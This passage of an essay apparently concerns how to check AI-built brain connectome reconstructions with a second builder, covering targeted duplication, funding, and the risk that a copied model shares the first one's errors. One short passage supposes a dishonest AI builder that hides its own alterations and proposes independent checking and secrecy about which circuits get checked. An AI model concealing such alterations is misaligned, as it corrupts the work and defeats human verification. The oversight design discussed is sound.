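Another option is to use the second builder only where the first is uncertain. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of places are hard, one builder makes 5,990 errors per million places, and full duplication leaves 2,501 of them hidden. If the first builder could mark exactly the hard places, having the second reconstruct only those would leave about 3,490 hidden. Checking 1 per cent of the places would therefore give 72 per cent of the benefit of full duplication. The saving in money would be smaller, since the second builder also has to process the tissue around each place. The savings that Huang and colleagues reported for Autoproof in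 the fly are some evidence that such targeting works.

This design doesn't catch errors the first builder makes with confidence, and a dishonest builder would not mark its own alterations as doubtful. Having a separately trained model choose which places to check would be safer.

A project could also duplicate the circuits that most influence the rest of the brain. Fewer than a billion of a person's 86 billion neurons lie outside the cortex and cerebellum, and they include cells that regulate sleep, arousal and mood throughout the brain. An error there could affect everything the emulation does. But these neurons are spread through much more than a hundredth of the brain's volume, so duplicating only them would save less than their number suggests. Nobody knows which circuits matter most to a person's character. The project should keep its choice of circuits secret until the first builder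 has delivered its work.

If the budget is small, the random sample should come first, because it is the only one of these designs that estimates the error rate for the whole brain. It can also show whether the two builders' reconstructions differ enough to justify a larger comparison.

### Who would pay

Governments and charities have paid for most of the large maps so far. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists a publicly funded British project that aims to work up to the mouse. Such funding can be unreliable. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH priorities in 2025 seem to have affected a $33 million Harvard-led project to map part of the mouse hippocampus, though the work has apparently continued.

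Funders who want a brain map have little reason to pay for the same one twice. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $500 million a year, so a second mouse reconstruction at $888 million would use nearly two years of that funding. It expects human emulation to require a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies on the scale of CERN.

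The first builder's developer has even less reason to pay, because a second builder might expose its mistakes. The money should therefore be set aside before scanning starts and held by someone other than the developer. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres to image whole mouse brains but says that many more groups could share the later software stages, which suggests that the work could be divided.

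### Why a cheap second builder may be a copy

A trained model is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy, so the cheapest way to get a second builder is to adjust an existing model slightly. The first builder's developer may well have started from the same model. Even developers who start from different models may save money by training them on the same public collection, such as *ConnectomeBench2*.

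The number of errors a second builder exposes matters more than its price. Suppose the first builder makes a million errors. An adjusted copy of it costs $100 million and repeats 95 per cent of them, so comparing the two reconstructions exposes the other 50,000, at $2,000 each. A separately developed builder costs $200 million but repeats only 40 per cent, so it exposes 600,000, at about $330 each. A buyer who compared only the prices would choose the copy, and would then take the close agreement between the two reconstructions as a sign of accuracy, even though they shared 950,000 errors.

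New training data would be a small part of the extra cost. At FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit, people could make 716,485 new proofreading decisions, as many as ConnectomeBench2 contains, in about 16,000 hours. Even at $100 an hour, this would cost about $1.6 million, less than 2 per cent of the cost of the cheapest second mouse reconstruction in the first table. Developing a new underlying model could cost far more. If only two or three companies make AI systems that can read a human brain, spending more on proofreading won't produce another such system.
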